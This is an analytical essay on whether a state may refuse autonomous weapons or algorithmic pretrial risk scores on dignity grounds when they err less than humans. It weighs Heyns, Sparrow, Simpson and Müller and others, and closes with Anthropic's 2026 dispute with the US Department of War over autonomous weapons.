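# Whether a more accurate machine may be refused on grounds of dignity when refusal costs lives

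## The choice between a better machine and a human decider

The dignity objection is the claim that letting a machine decide to kill or confine a person violates someone's dignity. Lawyers, campaigners and philosophers raise it mainly against two technologies: weapons that pick their own targets, and algorithms that forecast which defendants a court should hold in jail until trial. Many other objections to these machines concern their mistakes, and better engineering might answer those. Some people would still object on grounds of dignity even if the machine made fewer mistakes than the people it replaced. Refusing the machine would then mean that the human process kills or jails some people whom the machine would have spared.

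Suppose an army with a just cause must clear enemy fighters out of a district where 10,000 civilians live. Human crews and autonomous weapons would each kill 200 fighters, but the crews would kill 30 civilians and the autonomous weapons 20. The army would take the same ground with the same losses either way, so if it refused the machines, ten more civilians would die for no military gain.

The ten civilian lives saved are a net figure, because the 20 civilians whom the machines would kill need not be among the 30 whom the crews would kill. In the extreme case, the machines spare all 30 and kill 20 people who would otherwise have lived. Nobody can identify either group beforehand, but a civilian in the district faces an average risk of death of 3 in 1,000 if the crews go in and 2 in 1,000 if the machines do. The machines do not reduce the risk to enemy fighters, 200 of whom die in either case.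 The fighters still matter to the argument, because if death by machine violates a person's dignity, it presumably violates the dignity of the 200 fighters as well as that of the 20 civilians.

A similar choice can arise in a courtroom. Soon after an arrest, a judge in many legal systems decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The defendant has not been convicted, so much depends on a forecast of whether they will return for trial and stay out of trouble until then. A risk score is an algorithm's estimate of the chance that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. To produce it, analysts fit a statistical model to the records of past defendants, linking what the court knew at the hearing (such as the charge or earlier missed court dates) to what those defendants did after release. They then apply the model to the new defendant. The score becomes a decision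 only when a court adopts a rule, such as jailing everyone above a certain number.

Suppose that a court following such a rule would jail fewer defendants than its judges do, with no rise in missed court dates or new arrests. This is possible because judges jail some defendants who would have come back and release some who will not, and a score that sorts people better could correct enough of those errors. Keeping the judges would then mean jailing more people for no gain in safety or attendance.

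In his 2013 report on what he called lethal autonomous robots, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote that most legal and moral codes assume humans should make the decision when life or "other grave consequences" are at stake. He also wrote that legal systems around the world are reluctant to try people in their absence. Trials differ from attacks in a way that affects the argument, because a court's decision is about the defendant, who can often speak to the person making it, whereas most of the civilians who die in the district are not people anyone set out to judge.

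### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Heyns's UN report used nearly these words and noted that the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch, which wants such weapons banned, both accepted them. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of government experts that debates these weapons under a UN convention, similarly covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. It includes systems whose target parameters were set by a person. A weapon is therefore autonomous even if a commander launches it with the instruction to attack any armed man inside a given square for the next two hours.

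That commander has made a decision, but not about any particular person. Anews wrote after the November 2026 conference on these weapons, where states agreed only to two more years of work, that the operator may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when, or where. The pilot of a remotely operated drone, by contrast, can choose each target. A weapon can be autonomous with only a crude sensor and a fixed target profile, and a drone that uses artificial intelligence is not autonomous if a person makes the choice to fire.

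Writers on the subject often classify weapons by the human's place in the decision "loop". With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the weapon can act by itself while a person watches and may stop it. With humans out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets alone. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, gives the example of a sentry gun that a commander can switch off at any moment but that still counts as autonomous, because once on it chooses targets and fires at them. Heyns argued in his UN report that a right to override is of little use when a machine may settle on a target in nanoseconds, using information the supervisor cannot practically access. Human sign-off, a rule that a person must approve a machine's proposed decision before it takes effect,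 would put a human back in the loop. The machines in the district example work without it.

Some weapons of this general type are old. Heyns listed the Phalanx gun on American warships, which detects and engages incoming missiles, and Israel's Harpy, which seeks out and destroys radar emitters. Both attack objects. The dignity objection is strongest against machines that attack people, as those in the district do.

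The machines in this dispute "decide" only in a loose sense, because they are not moral agents. A moral agent can understand reasons, choose in light of them and answer for the choice. Heyns warned that "autonomy", as engineers use it, means nothing like free will, and that nobody can sensibly hold a robot responsible for a death. The GGE on LAWS agreed that the law of war places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, and none on machines. If a machine could weigh a life as a conscientious soldier does, sending it would look more like replacing one soldier with another, and the dignity objection would need a different form.

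Both sides assume that the machine lacks moral agency, but they draw opposite conclusions. Critics say that a machine without moral agency cannot respect the person it kills. Defenders answer that such a machine is only a tool, so the human who launches it remains the decider, as with a shell or a mine. Both can be right about the machine. The remaining question is whether it matters morally that a human chose the operation but no human chose the victim.

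### The law that binds both the crews and the machines

Two rules of the law of war govern the fighting in the district. Distinction requires an army to attack only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage.

When fighters wear ordinary clothes, distinguishing them from civilians requires interpreting their conduct, whereas in a battle between uniformed armies sight is nearly enough. Amanda Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, sets out the guidance of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on when a civilian may become a target. The person's acts must cross a threshold of harm, cause that harm directly, and aim to help one party to the conflict at the expense of another. Soldiers who are surrendering or too badly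 hurt to fight may not be targeted either. Heyns gave the hard case of a machine that must tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes.

Proportionality requires an attacker to weigh expected civilian harm against expected military gain before the attack, although the two are unlike things. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, as summarised by his namesake Sharkey, distinguishes an easy problem from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the munition that will kill the fewest children near a school, which software could conceivably do. He reserves the hard problem, deciding whether the military gain justifies any attack near the school, for an accountable human commander. The district example is compatible with this division, because a commander may have judged that clearing the district is worth 30 civilian deaths, and so worth 20.

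Neither rule contains a number. The crews and the machines might each satisfy both, and then the army could not choose between them on these two rules alone. It also follows that some civilian deaths are not mistakes in the strict sense. A crew may kill one man because it takes him for a fighter, and another because he lives beside a lawful target and the commander accepted the risk to him. In the district, saying that the machine "errs less" means that it kills fewer people who are not legitimate targets, whether by mistake or as an accepted risk. In the courtroom, it means that the score jails fewer defendants who would have returned to court and stayed out of trouble.

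### Dignity, and two ways of treating a wrong

In ordinary speech, "dignity" can mean rank, or composure under hardship. Sharkey discusses a puzzle that these uses create, since people say that concentration camp prisoners were robbed of their dignity, and also that every human being has a dignity nobody can take away. She reports the solution that these are different kinds of dignity. The dignity objection needs the second kind, the standing every person has that forbids treating them as a mere thing or a mere means, whatever good would come of it. Since a machine cannot destroy this kind of dignity, the objection is that whoever sent the machine ignored the victim's claim to be treated in a certain way.

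The idea of dignity owes most to the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, who in 1785 contrasted it with price. Whatever has a price can be replaced by something of equal worth. A person has no equivalent, so one must never treat a person merely as a means. The word "merely" allows for the harmless ways people constantly use one another, as a passenger uses a bus driver. It is wrong to use someone as if they had no purposes of their own.

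The machines in the district may not use anybody in this sense. The deaths of the 20 civilians serve no purpose, and the army would have preferred those people to be elsewhere. The charge therefore has to rest largely on the other half of the definition, that the army has let a device process human beings as things. Heyns makes this argument in later work that Sharkey describes, saying that the person under attack becomes an object to destroy, with no human enemy to ask for mercy.

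Suppose the charge is correct. It could still enter the decision in two ways. Someone who judges choices by their overall results can accept that death by machine is worse than other deaths, and will weigh the extra badness of the machine's killings against the ten lives. A side constraint, by contrast, is a moral limit on what may be done to a person, not one more harm to add to the total. For example, a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and sharing out his organs. Most people think she must not, and they do not reach that view by finding some hidden harm that outweighs the five deaths. On the threshold view, a side constraint holds until respecting it would lead to enough harm, so the surgeon must not kill the visitor to save five people but perhaps may do so to save a million.

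A constraint is harder to defend in the district than in the hospital. If the surgeon refuses, five people die of their illnesses but she has killed nobody, whereas if the army refuses the machines, its own crews kill 30 civilians. The army will kill people either way, so the constraint would restrict how it kills while causing it to kill more people. Someone can therefore think the surgeon is obviously right to refuse without having to think the same of the army.

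### The dispute in four premises

The argument for refusing the better machine can be laid out like this:

1. The machine errs less than the people who now decide.
2. A state should use the process that errs less, unless using it commits a wrong of its own.
3. Letting a machine decide whom to kill or jail does commit such a wrong.
4. That wrong is weighty enough to justify the extra deaths, or the extra jailings, that come with the human process.

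Someone who accepts premises 1 and 2 but denies premise 3 is led to the lives-saved argument, that a state must use the machine if it would kill fewer people who ought not to be killed. Someone who accepts all four premises must refuse the machine. Someone who accepts premise 3 but not premise 4 is led back to using it. They can admit that the machine wrongs its victims and still think the army should send it, much as breaking a promise can wrong a friend and still be right.

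Many opponents of autonomous weapons deny premise 1, and so deny that refusing the weapons would lose lives. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using such weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law, given the presence of civilians and of wounded or surrendering soldiers. This judgment about risk does not compare the machines with the crews who would otherwise be sent. Heyns gave reasons on both sides in his UN report. A robot cannot read intentions well, but it does not panic or take revenge. Where a frightened soldier might shoot at a doubtful figure, a robot could move closer and hold its fire until somebody shot at it. The district example grants premise 1 in order to test the dignity objection without relying on the machine's failings.

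Hardly anyone rejects premise 2 as a rule for a single battle. Heyns allowed that if machines could comply better with the law of war, there might be an obligation to use them, and he compared this to the claim by some human rights groups that armies should use "smart" bombs where they have them. As a matter of policy, though, he worried that governments might fight more often once their own soldiers were safe, so total deaths could rise even if each conflict killed fewer people. That is a serious reason against building the weapons, but it is an argument about outcomes and does not depend on dignity. It also does not apply in the district, where the army has a just cause and will fight whichever means it chooses.

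The dispute over dignity itself begins at premise 3. Its defenders need an objection that would remain even if the machine made fewer mistakes than people, or none. Some locate the wrong in the victim's death at the hands of something that cannot regard him as a person, others in what the act expresses about him (an expressive wrong, separate from the harm), and others in the loss of a human who has to carry the decision. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whom Sharkey calls the main critic of the argument, denies the premise in its general form. He accepts that these weapons could cause civilians enough dread to violate their dignity, but holds that missiles and remotely piloted drones can do the same. He does not accept that a machine's choosing the target demeans anyone by itself. Sharkey takes a milder position. She thinks that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways,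 that other weapons do so too, and that campaigners would be unwise to rely on dignity alone.

Premise 4 divides people who agree on premise 3. Heyns, in the UN report, called the question of whether machines may decide to kill an "overriding consideration". If the answer is no, nothing else can justify deploying them, even if they perform well and save lives on average. This is a side constraint with no threshold, so it would hold whether refusing the machines meant ten more deaths or ten thousand. An opponent can agree that it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill, and still reply that being shot by a human crew is no consolation to the ten. In the courtroom, the harm is time in jail, which a court can cut short, whereas it cannot undo a death, but that harm may fall on far more people. Anyone who believes in a threshold has to say how many lives, or how many months in jail, would override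 the constraint.

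## Whether states must use weapons that kill fewer civilians

On the lives-saved argument, the army in the district does wrong if it sends its crews, because ten more civilians then die for no military gain. The argument has four premises:

- The army has a just cause and will use force whichever weapon it chooses.
- The machines would kill fewer civilians than the crews and achieve the same military result.
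- An attacker must take every feasible precaution to spare civilians, and this duty covers the choice of weapon.
- No other consideration outweighs the duty.

The premise about force rules out a third option, which is to stay out of the district. If the army could stay out, the difference between 30 deaths and 20 would not show that it should send either the crews or the machines. If its cause were unjust, it would have to stay out, and sending the machines would make the attack less deadly but still wrong.

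Machines would kill fewer civilians in the district by stipulation, but elsewhere this is a question of fact, and the answer varies with the place. The philosopher Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, thinks machines might prove more reliable than people under water, in air-to-air combat, or against tanks and artillery in a defined area. He expected no ethical use of them for the foreseeable future against infantry or insurgents in cities, where he thought recognising a wounded soldier or weighing military advantage would take something close to human-level intelligence. Machines have improved a great deal since then. But if he is still roughly right, the argument has a practical weakness, because there are few civilians in the open sea and sky for a better machine to save. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, imagine a case in between, where machines patrol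 a defined area and attack only armoured vehicles, artillery or pick-up trucks carrying heavy machine guns. Civilians may drive through such an area, so a machine that sorted vehicles better than a pilot would save some of them.

### Counting deaths and sharing out risk

The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the most direct version of the argument. According to Sparrow, Arkin compares machines with soldiers as they actually behave, and cites the conduct of American troops in Iraq as evidence that soldiers often behave badly. He expects robots to stay calm, as Heyns also noted, and to have better sensors. Arkin can admit that it will be hard for machines to tell fighters from civilians, because his argument requires only that they do it better than people. If they do, fewer civilians die, which he considers a strong enough reason to send them.

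Sparrow objects that this reasoning works only for someone who cares only about the number of civilian deaths. According to much of just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how a state may fight, a lower death toll does not justify every means of achieving it. Simpson and Müller accept this and still defend the machines. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, for an expected 40 deaths. One policy halves everybody's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another cuts the risk for 19 million people to 1 in 19 million but raises it for the remaining million to 1 in 100,000. This leaves 11 expected deaths, one in the large group and ten in the small one. Yet it seems wrong, because it puts a million people in greater danger for the benefit of the others. Lenman concludes that anyone who imposes a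 risk must take all reasonable precautions for each person's safety and be able to justify those precautions to each of them.

Autonomous weapons may look like that second policy, since they take the army's own soldiers out of danger and leave the other side's civilians in it. Simpson and Müller reply that the civilians would otherwise be attacked by a human army, so the question is whether the machines make them safer than they would be then. They compare the weapons to a dam built above a valley that often floods. The dam might burst, but the villagers are better off if it is less likely to drown them than the floods were. In the district, the average civilian's risk falls from 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. In a real war the soldiers might gain more than the civilians, but it would be perverse to deny the civilians their smaller gain for that reason.

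Simpson and Müller draw two conditions from this. The machines must pose less risk to the other side's civilians than an all-human army would, and that risk must be as low as technologically feasible. A machine that posed less risk than human crews would still fail the second condition if it made errors its engineers could reasonably have removed.

A lower average risk can, however, come with a higher risk for some civilians. Suppose that 1,000 of the district's 10,000 civilians are labourers who carry long metal tools. The crews would kill 5 labourers and 25 other civilians, while the machines, which misidentify tools as rifles, would kill 12 labourers and 8 others. Total deaths fall from 30 to 20, but a labourer's risk rises from 5 in 1,000 to 12 in 1,000. On Lenman's principle the labourers have a complaint. Anyone who argues from fairness to each civilian therefore has to consider the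 risk to recognisable groups as well as the average, whereas Arkin, who argues from total deaths, does not.

Simpson and Müller claim only that using such machines can be permissible, and they leave several other objections open. But their reasoning also seems to support a duty to use them. If an army has both crews and machines ready and sends the crews, it exposes the average civilian to more risk than it had to. It owes those civilians a reason, and someone who raises the dignity objection has to supply one that they could accept.

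### Protecting the army's own soldiers

Another argument for a duty to use certain weapons starts from what a state owes its own troops. The philosopher Bradley Strawser defends a "principle of unnecessary risk" that a state should not expose its soldiers to lethal risk it could avoid while still carrying out a just task. He concludes that a military must use remotely piloted drones in place of crewed aircraft wherever it can without a significant loss of capability. He does not extend this conclusion to autonomous weapons, because he thinks the principled objections to them are strong enough to override the duty.

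In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), Erich Riesen argues that a state should spare its soldiers trauma and guilt, as well as death, if it can do so with an equally effective weapon. Even a drone pilot in Nevada, far from the fighting, risks trauma and guilt. Riesen's argument requires only that the machine follow the laws of war as well as the average human-controlled weapon does, so it would apply even if the machine saved no civilians.

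That argument differs from the one about the district, where the army's own losses are the same either way. A principle that protects soldiers could favour a machine that killed more civilians than the crews would. Simpson and Müller rule this out because they deny that an army may put the other side's civilians at greater risk to protect its own troops. A lower risk to soldiers can strengthen the case for a machine that spares civilians, but it cannot justify a machine on its own.

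Riesen's second argument does concern civilians and enemy fighters. Soldiers can seldom use non-lethal force without putting themselves in serious danger. A robot has no life to lose, so its commander can order it to disable weapons and spare the people carrying them. In the district, such machines might also spare many of the 200 fighters, and a civilian who kept a gun for protection might lose only the gun. Riesen admits that remotely controlled machines would share most of this advantage, but he favours autonomous ones because of the harm to the operators of remote ones.

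Defence officials and analysts often make a wider moral case. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy secretary of defense, promoted autonomous systems as cheaper weapons that "put fewer people in the line of fire". That year T. X. Hammes, a research fellow at the US National Defense University writing in a personal capacity, argued in the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* that a state which goes to war without the weapons to win sacrifices its own citizens. He wrote that jamming will cut the radio links that piloted drones depend on, and that only autonomy will let an army use thousands of drones at once. Hammes in effect denies that crews and machines would achieve the same military result. If the crews would lose the war, refusing the machines would lead to far more than ten deaths, though many of the dead would be the state's own people. His evidence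 about civilians on the other side is thin. He compares smart mines with older ones that explode under anybody, which does not show that a machine would be better than a crew.

### What Article 57 requires

The law of war has a rule close to the third premise. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. Those who plan or decide on an attack must also take all feasible precautions in choosing their means and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm.

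This rule can settle the choice between the crews and the machines when distinction and proportionality cannot. An attack that kills 30 civilians may be proportionate to the military gain and still break Article 57 if a feasible alternative would have achieved the same result with fewer civilian deaths. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military needs, so a commander might lawfully hold back a small stock of machines for a more dangerous battle. No such reason exists in the district example, because the machines are ready and take the same ground at the same cost.

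As worded, the rule on means and methods does not require a state to buy or build the machines. The duty falls on people planning an attack, who can choose only from the weapons they have. Article 36 of the same treaty requires a state developing or acquiring a weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use, but not whether another weapon would kill fewer civilians. A government that never bought the machines could therefore send its crews into the district without breaching the duty to choose the least harmful means available.

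The moral argument is harder to avoid by not buying the machines. A government that declined to buy them so that its commanders would never have to use them would still bring about the ten extra deaths. But buying weapons raises further questions, such as whether the money would save more lives elsewhere and what future governments would do with the machines. Riesen therefore claims only that states have strong reasons to spend some time and money on development, which is weaker than the duty of a commander who already has the weapon.

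In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns repeats a concession from his UN report that there may be a duty to use technology that improves targeting, and he places that duty on commanders. He gives the example of an enemy commander in a building with civilians inside. The law might allow an army to bomb the whole building, but a machine that could go in and attack only the enemy commander would spare the civilians. Heyns thinks its use could be acceptable because a person has chosen the target, the space is confined and the strike follows soon after launch.

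In his conclusion, Heyns limits the concession to machines under what he calls meaningful human control, which requires people to keep enough control over the use of force to be held responsible for it. In the district, a person chooses the area and the machines choose whom to kill, so the machines probably fall outside the concession. If so, Heyns would still forbid them, but he too thinks that saving civilians creates a duty unless something overrides it.

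He also cites the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' *General Comment No. 3 on the African Charter* (2015), which interprets the right to life for African states. Under paragraph 35, states should consider new weapons technologies in hostilities only if these "strengthen the protection of the right to life of those affected". This sets a condition for using a new weapon but does not oblige anyone to use a weapon that meets it, so it supports the lives-saved argument less than it appears to. The machines in the district would probably meet this condition, since they lower the civilians' average risk. Under paragraph 32, however, any machine autonomy in selecting human targets should be subject to meaningful human control, so a weapon could satisfy paragraph 35 and still be unacceptable. The comment is also soft law, meaning guidance that does not bind states as a treaty does.

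### Whether the standard is perfection

Sparrow has a reply that applies even if the machine kills fewer civilians than soldiers do. Suppose a soldier deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters. It is no excuse that other soldiers typically kill three. Since innocent lives are at stake, Sparrow suggests, "it might be argued that the relevant ethical standard is perfection". Soldiers could always refrain from killing civilians on purpose or through carelessness, so it is reasonable to demand that they do, even though they often fail. A commander who launches a machine that he expects to break the rules is accepting violations in advance, and Sparrow thinks this could be defended only by appeal to the total number of deaths.

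This reply does not cover all 20 deaths in the district, since some are accepted side effects of lawful attacks and others are honest mistakes that a careful person could also have made.

The soldier in Sparrow's example could have spared the two civilians, but the district's commander has no option in which every civilian lives. This difference matters for the deaths that remain. If the commander were choosing between two human units, one expected to kill 30 civilians wrongly and the other 20, he could not defend sending the worse unit on the ground that neither was perfect. Both choices may fail the standard of perfection, but that is no reason to prefer the one that falls further short.

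Sparrow could answer that choosing between a crew and a machine is unlike choosing between two human units. Crew members can choose rightly when they fire, so they are responsible for their wrongful killings. A machine cannot choose rightly or wrongly, so whoever sent it is responsible for its failures. This argument carries some weight for anyone who thinks avoiding doing wrong comes before preventing wrongs by others. But the commander picks his crews, knows their likely record and owes the civilians care himself. Simpson and Müller argue that adults who arm child soldiers are responsible for the killings that follow. Trained adults, unlike children, also answer for themselves, but the commander is still responsible for sending them when he had a safer option.

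Heyns rejects a standard of perfect compliance for machines, since humans do not meet it either, and would compare a machine with humans in the same situation. He still wants machines scrutinized more closely than the average soldier. He argues that other soldiers usually judge soldiers' conduct and tend to forgive it, and that a machine held only to that standard would get the same leniency. His position and Simpson and Müller's demand for the lowest feasible risk both keep part of Sparrow's point. If the machines kill fewer civilians than the crews, that may be reason enough to choose them today, but it does not excuse deaths that the designers or commanders could have prevented.

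### Cheaper force and more wars

The assumption that the army will fight anyway is much more reliable for one battle than for a general policy. Like Heyns, Sparrow worries that governments will go to war more readily when their own soldiers are safe. He also expects states to use robotic weapons more aggressively in peacetime, since no pilot is at risk. Simpson and Müller defend the machines but call this objection serious.

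On the district's figures, each operation with machines kills 20 civilians instead of the 30 that crews would kill, so total civilian deaths rise if governments launch more than one and a half times as many operations. Counting the 200 fighters as well, each operation kills 220 people instead of 230, and an increase in operations of less than 5 per cent is enough to cancel the saving. These calculations assume that every extra operation resembles the one in the district and that none of them prevents other deaths.

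Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, denies that reducing a state's own losses would lower the barrier to war, drawing largely on work by Maciej Zając. Strong states could already fight many wars with almost no losses. The United States could bomb most Caribbean countries into surrender with very few casualties, but the political, economic and moral consequences hold it back. Governments that ignore those consequences, Wood argues, usually ignore their own dead too, as Russia has in Ukraine. He adds that the objection would apply equally to body armour and field medicine, which also make war safer for the side that has them. Riesen makes a similar point, and says that critics need evidence that autonomous weapons would lower the barrier to war more than earlier technologies did.

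Wood also thinks some extra wars would be good ones. During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, killers murdered between 500,000 and 800,000 people in about 100 days, and the United States and the UN did not intervene. Wood blames the deaths of nineteen American servicemen in Somalia the year before, which had destroyed the political will to act. Bill Clinton, then president, later said intervention might have saved 300,000 people. Sending machines instead of troops would have removed that obstacle. Machines also let states help a victim of aggression without joining the war, since supplying weapons is less provocative than sending troops.

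However, the Rwandan example weakens Wood's first reply. If nineteen deaths could keep the United States out of a war it should have fought, the fear of casualties does restrain some governments, and it presumably also keeps them out of some wars they should not fight. Machines would reduce that restraint in both cases. Wood may be right that the extra wars would mostly be humanitarian, but Rwanda shows only that a government can be too reluctant to fight, and governments have also talked themselves into bad wars. The comparison with body armour is stronger, since few people would leave soldiers unprotected to make their leaders more cautious. But autonomy might remove far more risk than armour does, and neither side has settled the empirical question of how governments would respond.

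The objection, if sound, counts against building these weapons more than against using them in a battle already under way. Heyns compares them to anti-personnel landmines, which he thinks states should ban because the risk of abuse is so high, even though an army could conceivably use landmines lawfully in a particular case. Someone could likewise consistently hold that a commander who has the machines must use them and that governments should agree never to acquire them.

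## Objections that would remain if the machine made no mistakes

Most of the reasons given so far for refusing the machines concern results. The machines might kill more civilians than their makers expect, or governments that own them might start more wars. Defenders of the dignity objection mean it to be accuracy-independent, so that it holds whatever the results. An objection is accuracy-independent if it would remain even if the machine made no mistakes. It isn't enough for the objection to remain when the machine makes fewer mistakes than people, because some objections remain at that point but disappear once it makes none.

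Suppose the army in the district has a faultless machine, one that kills the 200 fighters and no civilians. Any objection that no longer applies was an objection to the machine's errors. The crews would still kill 30 civilians, so refusing the machine now leads to 30 additional civilian deaths instead of ten. The machine's only victims are the fighters, so any remaining objection has to rest on a wrong done to them, or perhaps to the society that sent the machine. Greater accuracy does not reduce that wrong, but it increases the number of civilians who die if the army refuses the machine.

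### Whether the wrong remains and whether it outweighs the lives

People who raise the dignity objection often conflate premises 3 and 4 of the argument for refusal. Even if the wrong remains however accurate the machine is, it can still be slight, so it does not follow that it outweighs the lives saved. Suppose a paramedic drives across a stranger's garden to reach a man whose heart has stopped. However good she is at resuscitation, she owes the stranger something for the flowerbeds, but hardly anyone thinks she should have taken the longer route.

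An objection that depends only on accuracy can be decisive as long as it holds. If the machines would kill 60 civilians in the district, the army should not send them, whether or not using them violates anyone's dignity.

### Heyns's two questions

In his 2017 article on the right to a dignified life, Heyns asks two questions about autonomous weapons. One is "Can they do it?", meaning whether machines can follow the law of war at least as well as people do. He imagines something like a Turing test, in which experts look at the outcomes of attacks and try to tell whether a person or a machine chose the targets. If someone objects only because machines would follow the law less well than people, Heyns calls the objection pragmatic, and better technology may remove it.

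Heyns asks "Should they do it?", meaning whether machines should hold the power of life and death over people even if they target well. Here he turns from civilians to people whom an army may lawfully kill. He assumes that the machine has hit a legitimate target, so only the manner of the killing is in dispute.

Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, had already called this second question an "overriding consideration", which saving lives could not outweigh if the answer was no. That claim is conditional, and the report recommended national moratoria and an international panel rather than a permanent ban. By 2017 he had dropped the condition and argued that full autonomy violates the rights to life and dignity.

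Heyns gives reasons for thinking the practice inherently wrong, among them that machines lack "morality and mortality" and that a human being should take responsibility for each life taken. In the conditional sentence, he also claims that an inherent wrong of this kind must override everything else, but he gives no separate reason for this in those paragraphs.

The 2017 article gives a legal argument for the inherent wrong. Human rights law forbids "arbitrary" killing, which in war usually means killing that breaks the law of war. Heyns follows the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that the law of war also implicitly requires a deliberate human decision to kill. People have no authority to kill without applying their minds, so they cannot give a machine that authority. If this is right, the faultless machine would kill 200 fighters arbitrarily, even though each was a lawful target. Heyns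 compares the programmer to a legislature that imposes a mandatory death penalty, because both decide in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die. He says this objection does not depend on how accurate the targeting is.

Some of Heyns's supporting reasons do depend on the machine making mistakes, at least if killing someone needlessly counts as a mistake. A mandatory death penalty is objectionable partly because it will condemn people whom a judge would have had good reason to spare. Heyns also argues that war is too varied for software to do justice to every case, and that a machine using all the force the law allows would kill people whom a soldier might have let live. These are all objections to unnecessary deaths, which a machine that killed only when necessary would avoid. They don't apply in the district, where the crews and the machines kill the same 200 fighters.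 The remaining requirement, that a human being decide, needs a deeper defence, such as the claim that people are wronged when they are killed by something that cannot regard them as people.

### What Heyns says about lives lost through refusal

Heyns ends the article by asking what follows if fully autonomous weapons become better than humans at targeting. He accepts that a ban could then lead to more deaths, and that its critics could probably show that a very large number of lives were at stake. He also bluntly states the charge against himself, that in the name of human rights he would give up a life-saving technology for something as vague as dignity.

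He makes three replies. First, he says, both ways of fighting are fallible, so one must weigh all their costs and benefits, including their effects on a dignified life. Second, societies do not always take the safest course. They forbid torture even where it might save lives, and they protect privacy against mass surveillance that might expose terrorist plots. Third, the weapons threaten several rights of several groups, so the conflict is not only between the civilians' right to life and the fighters' dignity. Machines would still kill some civilians by mistake, perhaps with nobody accountable, and they would affect the dignity of the people in whose name they killed.

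The appeal to weighing is hard to reconcile with the "overriding consideration" of 2013. If costs and benefits decide the matter, saving enough lives should justify using the machines, and Heyns would have to say how many. The comparison with torture fits the earlier position better, since many people would forbid torture however many lives it saved. But a state that refuses to torture leaves the prisoner unharmed, whereas an army that refuses the machines still sends crews to kill the same fighters. Surveillance is a closer comparison, because it invades everyone's privacy even if it identifies only real terrorists. The example shows that people sometimes accept extra risk to protect a value other than safety, but not that they would accept unlimited risk.

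Heyns's point about several rights is weakest when the machine is most accurate. A faultless machine makes no mistakes for anyone to answer for, and even the machine that kills 20 civilians makes fewer mistakes than the crews. Heyns also argues that nobody should rank the right to life above dignity, because that right protects a dignified life and not mere biological existence. But the civilians whom the crews would kill would also lose dignified lives.

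### Accountability and arms races

One objection is that there might be no one to hold accountable for a machine's mistakes, however few it made. In a 2020 lecture, *Assessing the Intersection Between Technology and Human Rights*, Heyns supposed for illustration that people make targeting mistakes 40 per cent of the time and computers 10 per cent, and asked who would answer for the 10 per cent. On those figures, a machine would prevent 30 mistakes in every 100 decisions, but there might be no one to blame for the other ten. If the machine made no mistakes, the objection would lapse, except for any duty to answer morally for lawful killings.

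Lawyers may also be able to close the responsibility gap while the machine still makes mistakes. Among the options Heyns lists in the UN report, states could assign responsibility before deployment, split it among several people, or require the machines to record their operations so that someone could review every lethal use. But he says responsibility "could be an overriding issue", since a weapon whose effects nobody can answer for would be unethical and unlawful. Whether it is overriding depends on whether such remedies work. No comparable remedy exists for the objection that a machine should not be deciding at all.

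Objections about arms races would remain, because rival states would want a machine that never missed even more than one that sometimes did, and they would compete harder to build or steal it. Heyns also warns that governments could turn these weapons on their own people, and repeats the remark that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups. This objection would remain too, because a machine that made no mistakes would still carry out unjust orders.

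An objection that would remain even if the machine made no mistakes is therefore not necessarily about dignity. To isolate the dignity objection, suppose that the army uses its faultless machine in this one battle, that no other state ever acquires one, and that no government misuses it. The worries about arms races and repression then disappear, since they concern what happens afterwards. Anyone who still objects on behalf of the 200 fighters is making the dignity objection.

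### Refusals that rest on reliability

Someone can refuse to supply or use autonomous weapons without making the dignity objection. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a dispute with the US Department of War (the Pentagon), which wanted contractors to allow "any lawful use" of their models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

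Amodei gives different kinds of reasons for his two refusals. He calls mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and he fears it because powerful AI would do it so well. About weapons he writes that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough", and that he will not knowingly put American troops and civilians at risk. He says the weapons also need oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist. But he thinks fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, and he says Anthropic offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable. Nothing in the statement is an objection to a faultless machine under proper oversight, and Amodei does not mention the dignity of the people such a machine would kill.

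The two refusals ended the negotiations. The next day, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that the talks had reached an impasse over them and that Hegseth was moving to designate the company a supply chain risk. The government did so in March under two statutes, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a California court overturned one of the designations as invalid and retaliatory. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September by two votes to one, and Anthropic has challenged that ruling. The judges were deciding questions of procurement law and free speech, so neither outcome bears on whether the company was right about the weapons.

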